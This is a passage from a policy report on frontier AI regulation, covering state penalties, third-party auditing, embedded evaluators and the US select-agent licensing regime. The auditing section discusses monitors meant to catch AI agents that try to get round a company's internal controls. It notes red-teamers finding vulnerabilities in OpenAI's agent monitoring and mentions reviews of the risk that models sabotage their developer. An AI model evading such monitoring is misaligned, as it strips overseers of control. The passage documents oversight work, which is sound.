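Only SB 53 was in force during 2026. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The attorney general can sue for penalties. The prominent state cases against AI companies, including the eight lawsuits against OpenAI in October, relied on consumer protection laws instead.

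There are practical reasons for that choice. A prosecutor in a consumer case can point to an injured user and a misleading advertisement. Proving that a company broke its own safety framework requires records of internal tests and someone who understands them. The framework may also be so vague that no conduct clearly violates it.

New York is hiring staff to enforce the RAISE Act. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the act from January. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the unit will also provide technical expertise for other investigations across the attorney general's office. The unit's priorities include data privacy, digital scams and online safety, so RAISE Act enforcement will have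 to compete for its lawyers' time with cases that have many more visible victims.

New York has another advantage in that the new AI office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules, including additional reporting requirements, so the state can correct some omissions without a new statute. But New York's law expressly allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor caused the harm. A company could use this defence if a criminal misused its model, but the defence would be less relevant if the company filed an incident report late.

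Like New York, Illinois charges developers for the cost of supervising them. From 2027, each large developer must file a yearly disclosure statement with the emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the act. This gives the agency income that doesn't depend on the yearly state budget. But a developer that fails to file faces a penalty of only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus the fees it owes.

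### How much a penalty deters

The simplest way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the penalty by the chance the company will have to pay it. For the hypothetical developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, suppose regulators detect one breach in five and always impose the maximum penalty.

| | $1 million cap | 3 per cent fine |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1.2 billion |
| Expected cost of a breach | $0.2 million | $240 million |
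| Time the developer takes to earn that much revenue | Less than 3 minutes | A little over 2 days |

The developer takes in about $770 million a week, so a $1 million state penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Hiring more inspectors would barely strengthen deterrence under the state laws, even if regulators caught every breach. Under the EU's rule, however, raising the detection rate from one in five to one in two would increase the expected penalty for a breach from $240 million to $600 million.

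The developer's gain from breaking the law is only the extra profit from the breach, since most of its customers would pay for its existing models anyway. Suppose that skipping a safety test lets the company release a model earlier, and that each week gained is worth 5 per cent of weekly revenue, or about $38 million. The state penalty would not deter the company from skipping the test, even to save a single week. The EU fine would deter it if the time saved was six weeks or less, but beyond that the breach would be profitable.

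The calculation also assumes a single violation, but the state caps apply per violation, and a court might count several missing documents or false statements separately. Matching the EU's maximum would take 1,200 violations at $1 million each, which is hard to imagine for one model.

No single detection rate applies to every breach. Anyone can see that a company has failed to publish its framework, but only a few employees may know that it concealed an incident. The maximum penalty is also a poor guide to the usual penalty, because state penalties depend on the severity of the violation. An EU fine may come years after the breach, when the managers who made the decision have left.

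Other consequences could outweigh the fine. If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU and all of that depended on the model, withdrawing the model there for two months would cost it about $1.3 billion in sales, more than the maximum fine. A proven breach could also drive away customers, help injured people win lawsuits and make it harder to recruit researchers. These consequences give even the state laws some force, because those laws require disclosures that customers and courts can use. They deter breaches least reliably when the public never learns of them.

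The calculation also doesn't compare the penalty with the harm. Suppose a breach adds one chance in a hundred of a disaster that costs $1 billion, the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under the state laws. The expected harm is $10 million, 50 times the expected state penalty but far less than the expected EU penalty. If the disaster cost $100 billion, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and neither penalty would be enough. A company can't pay a fine larger than its means, so for the worst risks a regulator needs the power to stop a model.

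### One national rule or several state laws

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, a principle called pre-emption. Congress has not used this power against the frontier AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce.

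The order does not itself displace any state law, as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains. A challenge would need further action by a federal agency or court. Meanwhile, companies should assume that the California and New York requirements remain fully in effect.

Supporters of a single national rule object to the "emerging patchwork" of state laws that *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes. A developer usually releases the same model throughout the country, so the strictest state can set the rules for people who have no vote there. Each new state law could also add its own definitions, forms and deadlines. Federal agencies know more about biological weapons and cyberattacks than a state emergency office does, partly because much of the evidence is classified. And a single regulator could hire the specialists that several states would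 otherwise compete for.

State laws for frontier developers differ little so far. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same thresholds and core duties, and Crowell & Moring consider these shared rules a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger, can meet all three states' deadlines. Illinois also requires yearly outside audits, but only for large developers, which can afford them.

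States have imposed duties on AI developers while Congress has not. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no developer in the country would have a statutory duty to publish a safety framework or report a critical incident. Separate state laws also let legislators compare approaches. Within a few years, they may know whether a 72-hour deadline produces better reports than a 15-day one, and whether outside audits find anything that companies missed.

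The argument for a national rule is strongest if the rule is at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces. Congress could set a minimum standard and let states add to it, which would allow them to keep experimenting but leave a risk of conflicting requirements. Or it could set a uniform standard that no state may exceed, which would be simpler for companies, but any mistake in it would apply nationwide. The Congress that meets in January 2027 may have to choose between these approaches, since Crowell & Moring report that its incoming majorities have promised federal legislation on AI.

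As a compromise, Illinois requires its emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are at least as strict as the state's own rules on incident reporting. A developer can then comply with the designated federal rule instead, but breaking that rule also violates the Illinois act. To qualify, the federal rule must also require independent audits, so a national law based only on disclosure would leave developers subject to both sets of rules unless Congress expressly displaced the state's.

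## Having outsiders audit AI developers

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires large developers to hire an outsider every year to check their compliance. In a third-party audit, someone outside a company examines its claims and controls. How much the audit uncovers depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and who reads the report.

### From a claim to a finding

People use the word "audit" for several kinds of work. Testing a model means giving it questions or tasks and measuring the results, which shows what it did under those conditions. Auditing a company's controls means checking whether staff and software do what the company claims, for example by comparing its security rules with its access logs. Certification means checking a company or product against a published standard and issuing a certificate if it meets the requirements. A developer can hold an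 ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and have a model that does well in safety tests, yet still let too many employees copy the model's weights.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring software catches AI agents that try to get round the company's internal controls. An audit of that claim has six steps:

1. Choose the claim. "Our monitoring works" is too vague to test, so the auditor turns it into "the software flags at least 95 per cent of attempts within an hour".
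2. Fix the criteria before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the company can argue afterwards that a missed attempt did not count.
3. Obtain access to the software, its logs and the engineers who handle its alerts.
4. Gather evidence. The auditor can stage attempts and count the misses, look for agents that the software does not cover, and ask engineers what they did about past alerts.
5. Report the result, including anything the auditor could not check.
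6. Follow up. The company repairs the faults and the auditor tests the repairs.

The fourth step can take a lot of work. If the software caught only 95 per cent of attempts, the chance that it would catch all of n staged attempts would be 0.95^n. That chance falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so the auditor needs at least 59 attempts without a miss to support a claim of 95 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence. A claim of 99 per cent detection would need 299 at the same confidence level.

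Even then, the result covers only the kinds of attack the auditor thought of. The company may learn more from one new way past the software than from hundreds of failed attempts with known methods. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

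### What the auditor may see

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The interface that customers use | How the released model responds | Earlier versions and models that only employees use |
| Internal documents and logs | Whether the company followed its written procedures | Anything that nobody recorded or handed over |
| Weights and versions saved during training | What the model does without safeguards, and when a behaviour first appeared | How employees use the model and respond to warnings |
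| Staff and daily work | Why managers made a decision, and whether practice matches the documents | Whatever the employees do not know or will not disclose |

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, a company's monitoring may not cover every place where employees use AI. Apollo would gain work from the access it recommends, but its argument holds whoever does the auditing.

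Giving auditors more access also creates more risk. An auditor with a copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves, and one who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. A developer can reduce both risks by letting auditors work only on its premises, but this makes it easier for the developer to watch what they look at.

Readers of an audit report need to know how much work went into a finding of "no serious problems". *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell them. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification designed to give reliable answers even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

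Anthropic has its own three-tier system for outside evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, and those in the top tier have access similar to an employee's. These tiers define what an evaluator is allowed to do, whereas Brundage and colleagues' levels describe how much confidence the result deserves.

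### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can replace a strict one, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The best test of whether this matters is a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

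Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants they audited later cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money and how much from the repeated measurements.

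In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill report a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when they had visited the same factory before, which is a reason to rotate auditors. The study was not an experiment, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

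However, a 2002 study of financial audits by Mark DeFond and colleagues found no significant link between how much auditors earned from a client for services other than the audit and how willing they were to warn that the client might fail. The researchers suggested that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees. AI auditors have shorter track records to protect and, so far, little reason to fear a lawsuit.

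According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it access and free use of their models. A developer that disliked a report could therefore still punish METR by refusing access next time. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends are less exposed to this pressure, because their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work. A state could also copy the Gujarat experiment by charging developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and paying a second team to repeat some of the checks.

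### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois uses none of these arrangements. It became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, as Levi and colleagues note. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

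The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services. Nothing in the act prevents a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

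Auditors may see everything "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. The developer can require them to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The act has no procedure for settling disputes between them over what is necessary.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must describe the evidence and any conflicts of interest. But a developer with a weak framework can still pass the audit, and the auditor does not have to test any models.

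Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general and the emergency management agency also get a redacted copy, so the company may remove trade secrets and security details even from the version it gives the state. But the act's freedom of information rules mention unredacted reports held by the state, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The company must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, and for five years afterward.

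A developer that skips the audit faces the act's main civil penalty, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a bad report. The developer could sue the auditor for breach of contract, but it has little reason to sue over a lenient report. People harmed by a model might try to sue the auditor for negligence under existing law. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender who had relied on certified accounts, partly because accountants might otherwise face unlimited claims from strangers. Careless auditors risk only their reputation if they have no liability, but few firms would take the job if they faced unlimited liability for a disaster caused by AI. A legislature that wanted auditors to pay for their mistakes would therefore probably need to cap the amount.

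### California's auditor registry and SB 813

California passed two laws in September 2026 to regulate AI auditors, though it does not require developers to be audited. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably includes checking whether a developer follows its safety framework but not a simple test of a model.

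A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work, such as a control it designed for the client. It may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the subject of that audit while at the client in the previous 12 months. The auditor must state in its report what it could not assess, describe gaps in its access, and keep the supporting evidence for ten years.

An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes for a job at the company can apply as soon as the report is finished.

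AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state but doesn't license them. An auditor describes its services and methods to the state but doesn't have to pass an examination. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

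The registry could be expensive for small organisations. The agency estimated that a 2025 version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would be affordable for a large accounting firm but not for many non-profits.

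The second law lets the agency designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations". The agency must publish the criteria by 2028, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to use these organisations, which may charge market rates to the companies they assess. The organisations must be free of those companies' control, and their pay must not depend on the result.

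Legislators removed much of what would have made SB 813 powerful. According to the California Assembly analysis, a new state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for auditors to apply in one earlier version. Under an even earlier version, if someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives developers less reason to pay for an audit, but it also prevents them from relying on a lenient one to defeat a lawsuit.

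### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

When Dario Amodei called for an industry slowdown on 12 September 2026, he also pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The White House Accord later that month added a promise of external auditors.

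Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but if it offends Anthropic, it could lose the joint business as well as the audit fee.

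The next arrangement was more independent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that they work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's terms, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

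| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, which can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
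| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the limits affected its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports these terms and welcomes the project, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

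Among OpenAI's other evaluators, METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can choose what to investigate. It will also check whether OpenAI's monitoring recognises such behaviour. Transluce will assess the tests that OpenAI runs after training and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results in release decisions. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

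Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, while Anthropic and OpenAI can end their arrangements. Another objection, from Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, is that six people cannot both read everything a frontier developer produces and design their own tests. He expects them to find real problems where they have time to look and to leave much of the company unexamined.

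### What outside examinations have found

METR had examined AI developers before its staff worked in their offices. In 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. This was enough to check the company's reasoning, but METR depended on Anthropic to provide the right documents.

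In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered a single month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, an assurance that only an examiner who has seen the redacted material can give.

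METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating AI research. Much of the evidence was not public, including the results of internal tests and a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of its report. METR (2026) updated the review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report, and promised another update if the actual changes affected its conclusions.

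Readers can compare two versions of a published report, but they cannot see whether OpenAI has repaired the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring, because a full description would also help anyone who wanted to evade the monitoring. If the same team tested it again and only the number of remaining weaknesses were made public, readers would learn whether the repairs had been made without seeing the details.

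### Too few auditors

If each of the Accord's six signatories hosted a permanent team of six, they would need 36 evaluators, and in Krell's view even that would be too few. The same organisations already work at several companies. METR, for example, works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. ARI argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government must provide the first audits and approve any private auditors who later take over. Government agencies would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

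Accounting firms could quickly supply more people. They know how to sample records, document evidence and manage conflicts of interest, and Illinois lets auditors hire or contract technical specialists. Accounting firms could check who had access to the weights and whether managers followed the safety framework, leaving model tests to groups such as METR and Apollo. But many large accounting firms also sell consulting services, and a firm that helped a developer build its controls should not audit them. Illinois gives developers until January 2028 to find skilled and independent auditors, while the companies that signed the Accord promised to hire theirs by the end of 2026.

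## Licensing laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

Nobody in the United States may keep plague bacteria for research until the Federal Select Agent Program has approved the site, the staff and the work. The program's inspectors can arrive unannounced, whereas outside evaluators enter an AI developer's offices by invitation. Two agencies have run this licensing regime since 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates threats to people, the Department of Agriculture regulates threats to animals and plants, and they share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals.

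### From the list to the licence

Select agents and toxins are the microbes and poisons on an official list, such as anthrax, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus and ricin. When deciding what to list, officials consider how contagious an agent is, whether treatments exist and how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it, according to the list's December 2024 update in the Federal Register.

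A list makes it easy for a laboratory to tell whether the rules apply, but it is slow to change. The law calls for a review every two years. The docket for the latest review dates from 2020, but CDC published its proposal, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), in January 2024, and the changes took effect on 16 January 2025. The changes removed three species of *Brucella* that had been among the agents laboratories registered most often. New entries also need a transition period. When officials added the SARS virus and two haemorrhagic fever viruses in October 2012, laboratories had 60 days to declare any they held, and newly covered laboratories had 180 days to meet the other requirements, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012).

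A university that wants to study plague must submit an application naming the agents, the rooms, the planned work and the people who will have access. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024, officials then inspect the site and issue a certificate once the university meets every requirement. The certificate covers only the work it describes. In 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments, of which 551 changed research objectives and 47 changed rooms. Organisations must typically renew their registration at least every three years.

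Everyone with access to these pathogens needs a security risk assessment, and the rules in the eCFR require applicants to submit their details to the Attorney General. An FBI unit then searches electronic records for legal bars such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had clearance. The FBI identified 18 people that year who were barred from access, and none of the four who appealed succeeded. Clearance lasts three years, but the FBI cannot tell from records alone whether a scientist with a clean past has become dangerous.

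Stricter rules apply to "Tier 1" agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, which carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Laboratories must assess whether employees are suitable before giving them access to these agents, and must continue to monitor those employees afterwards. Just over half of registered organisations have approval for Tier 1 agents.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) also requires every organisation to appoint a responsible official, train its staff, keep records and write plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. Tier 1 agents must be kept behind at least three security barriers, and guards or police must normally be able to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. The required level of containment depends on the agent and the work. In 2024, 181 organisations had approval to work at biosafety level 3, and eight at level 4, the highest.

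The programme must approve each transfer of an agent between laboratories, and the recipient must be registered. It approved 231 transfers in 2024. It must also approve a few kinds of experiment individually, such as making an agent resistant to a drug used against it. In 2024 it received and approved two such requests, both to produce versions of botulinum neurotoxin.

### Inspections, accidents and penalties

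The 2024 report was still the newest annual report in the July 2026 copy of CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. It gives these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Organisations referred for possible civil penalties | 1 |
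| Security matters passed to the FBI | 14 |

The Federal Select Agent Program appears to have carried out about 169 inspections in 2025. No official count has appeared, but the program issued 164 final inspection reports that year, seven of them for 2024 inspections, and another 12 were pending at the end of December. Twelve per cent of the reports were late, nearly all because Congress had let funding lapse for 43 days at the agencies that run the program. A licensing system that depends on annual funding can lose much of its staff for weeks while the laboratories stay open.

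The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires laboratories to report a theft or loss immediately, even if they later recover the material. Eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping problems, such as failing to note that someone had used or destroyed a sample. In the ninth, the laboratory recovered the material.

A "release" can be a needlestick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet, so the 273 reports are not a count of pathogens that escaped into the community. None of the releases caused illness. Laboratories gave medical monitoring or treatment to 945 people after these incidents, 876 of whom were at unregistered organisations. Staff in a diagnostic laboratory may open a sample before anyone knows that it contains a select agent. The laboratory must then report the finding and either destroy the sample, transfer it to a registered laboratory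 or register itself.

According to the programme, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. The programme does not count Malcolm Casadaban, a University of Chicago scientist who died in 2009 after being infected with a weakened strain of plague, because it had exempted that strain from its rules.

When inspectors find serious problems, the programme may invite the laboratory to join a voluntary corrective action plan, which requires regular progress reports, as described in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. A laboratory that declines has 30 days to fix the problems or risks suspension or revocation of its registration. The programme can also refer it to investigators, who may seek civil penalties. The 2002 statute set the maximum at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000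 for an organisation, before adjustments for inflation. Possessing a select agent without registering is punishable by up to five years in prison.

Suspension can harm a laboratory more than a fine. A Texas A&M University employee became infected with *Brucella* in 2006, but the university did not report the case until an activist obtained its records the following year. CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents before any court had ruled on a penalty, and the university later paid $1 million to settle the case.

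The programme regards the small number of violations as evidence that most laboratories comply. Suspensions could also be rare because inspectors prefer correction to punishment, but the programme issued only two notices in 2025 for violations that needed urgent action, which supports its view. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent of all the laboratories it oversees, because its parent departments run some of them.

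### How attacks and accidents changed the rules

In 1995, an Ohio man named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Prosecutors charged him with fraud because possessing the bacteria was legal. Congress responded in 1996 with a law under which laboratories that shipped or received listed agents had to register. The government could still be unaware of a laboratory that already had anthrax and never transferred it.

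The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and exposed this gap. Congress barred certain people from possessing select agents and then, in the Bioterrorism Act of 2002, required laboratories to register possession and use as well as transfers. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002), an interim rule the health department issued that December, set out the new duties. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), issued that March, was the final version.

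The FBI later concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, had sent the letters. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could try him. If the FBI was right, the attacker had authorised access, and background checks based on criminal records were poorly suited to catching such a person. A 2010 executive order directed officials to create Tier 1, and the 2012 rules put it into effect.

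Accidents led to the next major changes. In 2014, a CDC laboratory potentially exposed dozens of the agency's staff to anthrax by sending other laboratories samples it had failed to kill. The following year, the Defense Department disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah, had for years been shipping live anthrax samples as dead ones. New rules in the Federal Register (2017) included requirements for inactivating select agents, the step that had failed in both cases.

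### What the list leaves out

A registered laboratory must follow the rules even if private investors pay for all its research. But the programme does not cover an unlisted pathogen, however dangerous an experiment makes it, unless the modified version is on the list. The 2024 list includes certain hybrids of the original SARS virus and SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, but not ordinary SARS-CoV-2. A private company that makes an unlisted virus more transmissible may therefore need neither a select agent licence nor permission from a federal funder.

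The programme also can't inspect a laboratory it doesn't know about. In December 2022, a local code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory with about 1,000 mice and thousands of samples, some labelled as HIV, malaria and SARS-CoV-2. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2023 that CDC identified no select agents but did not test the samples, even though one freezer was labelled "Ebola". None of the three pathogens named on the sample labels was a select agent, so the laboratory did not have to register with the programme to hold them.

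Unregistered material also turns up in respectable institutions. In 2014, government scientists found vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites a federal notice of September 2026 that counts at least 100 discoveries of select agents or toxins at unregistered sites since 2003. CDC has proposed a form for reporting these discoveries, which would help officials learn from them, but someone would still have to find the material first.

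### What the rules cost researchers

Beatrice Dias and colleagues' 2010 study, *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the 2001 and 2002 laws, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, as a control. The number of papers and authors rose after 2002, and collaboration between organisations grew. But authors left the field faster than in the control group, and each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in American research funding.

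The study does not show that paperwork caused the whole increase. Federal spending on biodefence rose sharply after the anthrax letters, and spending some of that money on new buildings or less promising projects would also have reduced the number of papers per dollar. The control comparison makes it more likely that something specific to select agents drove scientists away, but that could have been the security rules, the fear of prosecution or the end of a grant.

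Approval can take years. By its own figures, the programme considered 15 applications for new registrations in 2024, 12 of them from earlier years. It approved one that had been pending since 2019. The applicant may have caused some of that delay, since a laboratory may still be building or correcting problems, but the report doesn't show how much. Even so, a researcher on a three-year grant could not wait that long. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew from the programme. Some may have given up useful research because of the rules, although all three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

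### Controlling risky research through its funding

The licence mainly determines who may hold an agent and under what conditions. For most of the past 15 years, the US government has relied on funding conditions to decide whether scientists should make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011, two teams led by Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The government introduced its first policy on such dual-use research in 2012 and added others in 2014 and 2017.

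A policy issued in May 2024 combined these rules. One category covered experiments with listed agents that could have harmful uses, and another covered research that might create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. Research in the second category required review by both the institution and the funding department. Kuiken (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, said Congress could wait to see how agencies applied the policy once it took effect.

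Congress never got that chance, because President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months. The order also suspended federally funded research that might qualify as "dangerous gain-of-function". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists the notices the agency issued in May and June 2025 on applying the order.

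It arrived as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. The policy, which bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, drops the list of agents and defines such research by its outcome. An experiment qualifies if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven results, such as making a vaccine less effective or reviving an extinct agent, and could have serious consequences for society. Research that only has the potential to qualify can still receive money after a review:

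1. The scientist assesses the project against the definition and signs a statement of the result.
2. If the project might qualify, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution analyse its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the research from becoming dangerous.
4. A single national body of independent reviewers makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days.
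5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly crosses the risk threshold must stop the work immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. The national body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists denied any such risk.

| | Select Agent Program | July 2026 research policy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Possessing, using or transferring a listed agent | Federal funding for life sciences, then an experiment's likely results |
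| Who decides first | Government officials, after an inspection | The scientist and the institution |
| How officials check | Visits to the laboratory and its records | Mainly signed statements, reviews and audits |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of permission to work with the agent, and prison for some offences | Loss of current funding and up to five years without eligibility, plus penalties under other laws |

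Defining dangerous research by its outcome covers pathogens that nobody thought to list. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes this approach because no list can anticipate every experiment. He also notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the US government's policy did not define "concern" and had not yet named the countries with which it prohibits research.

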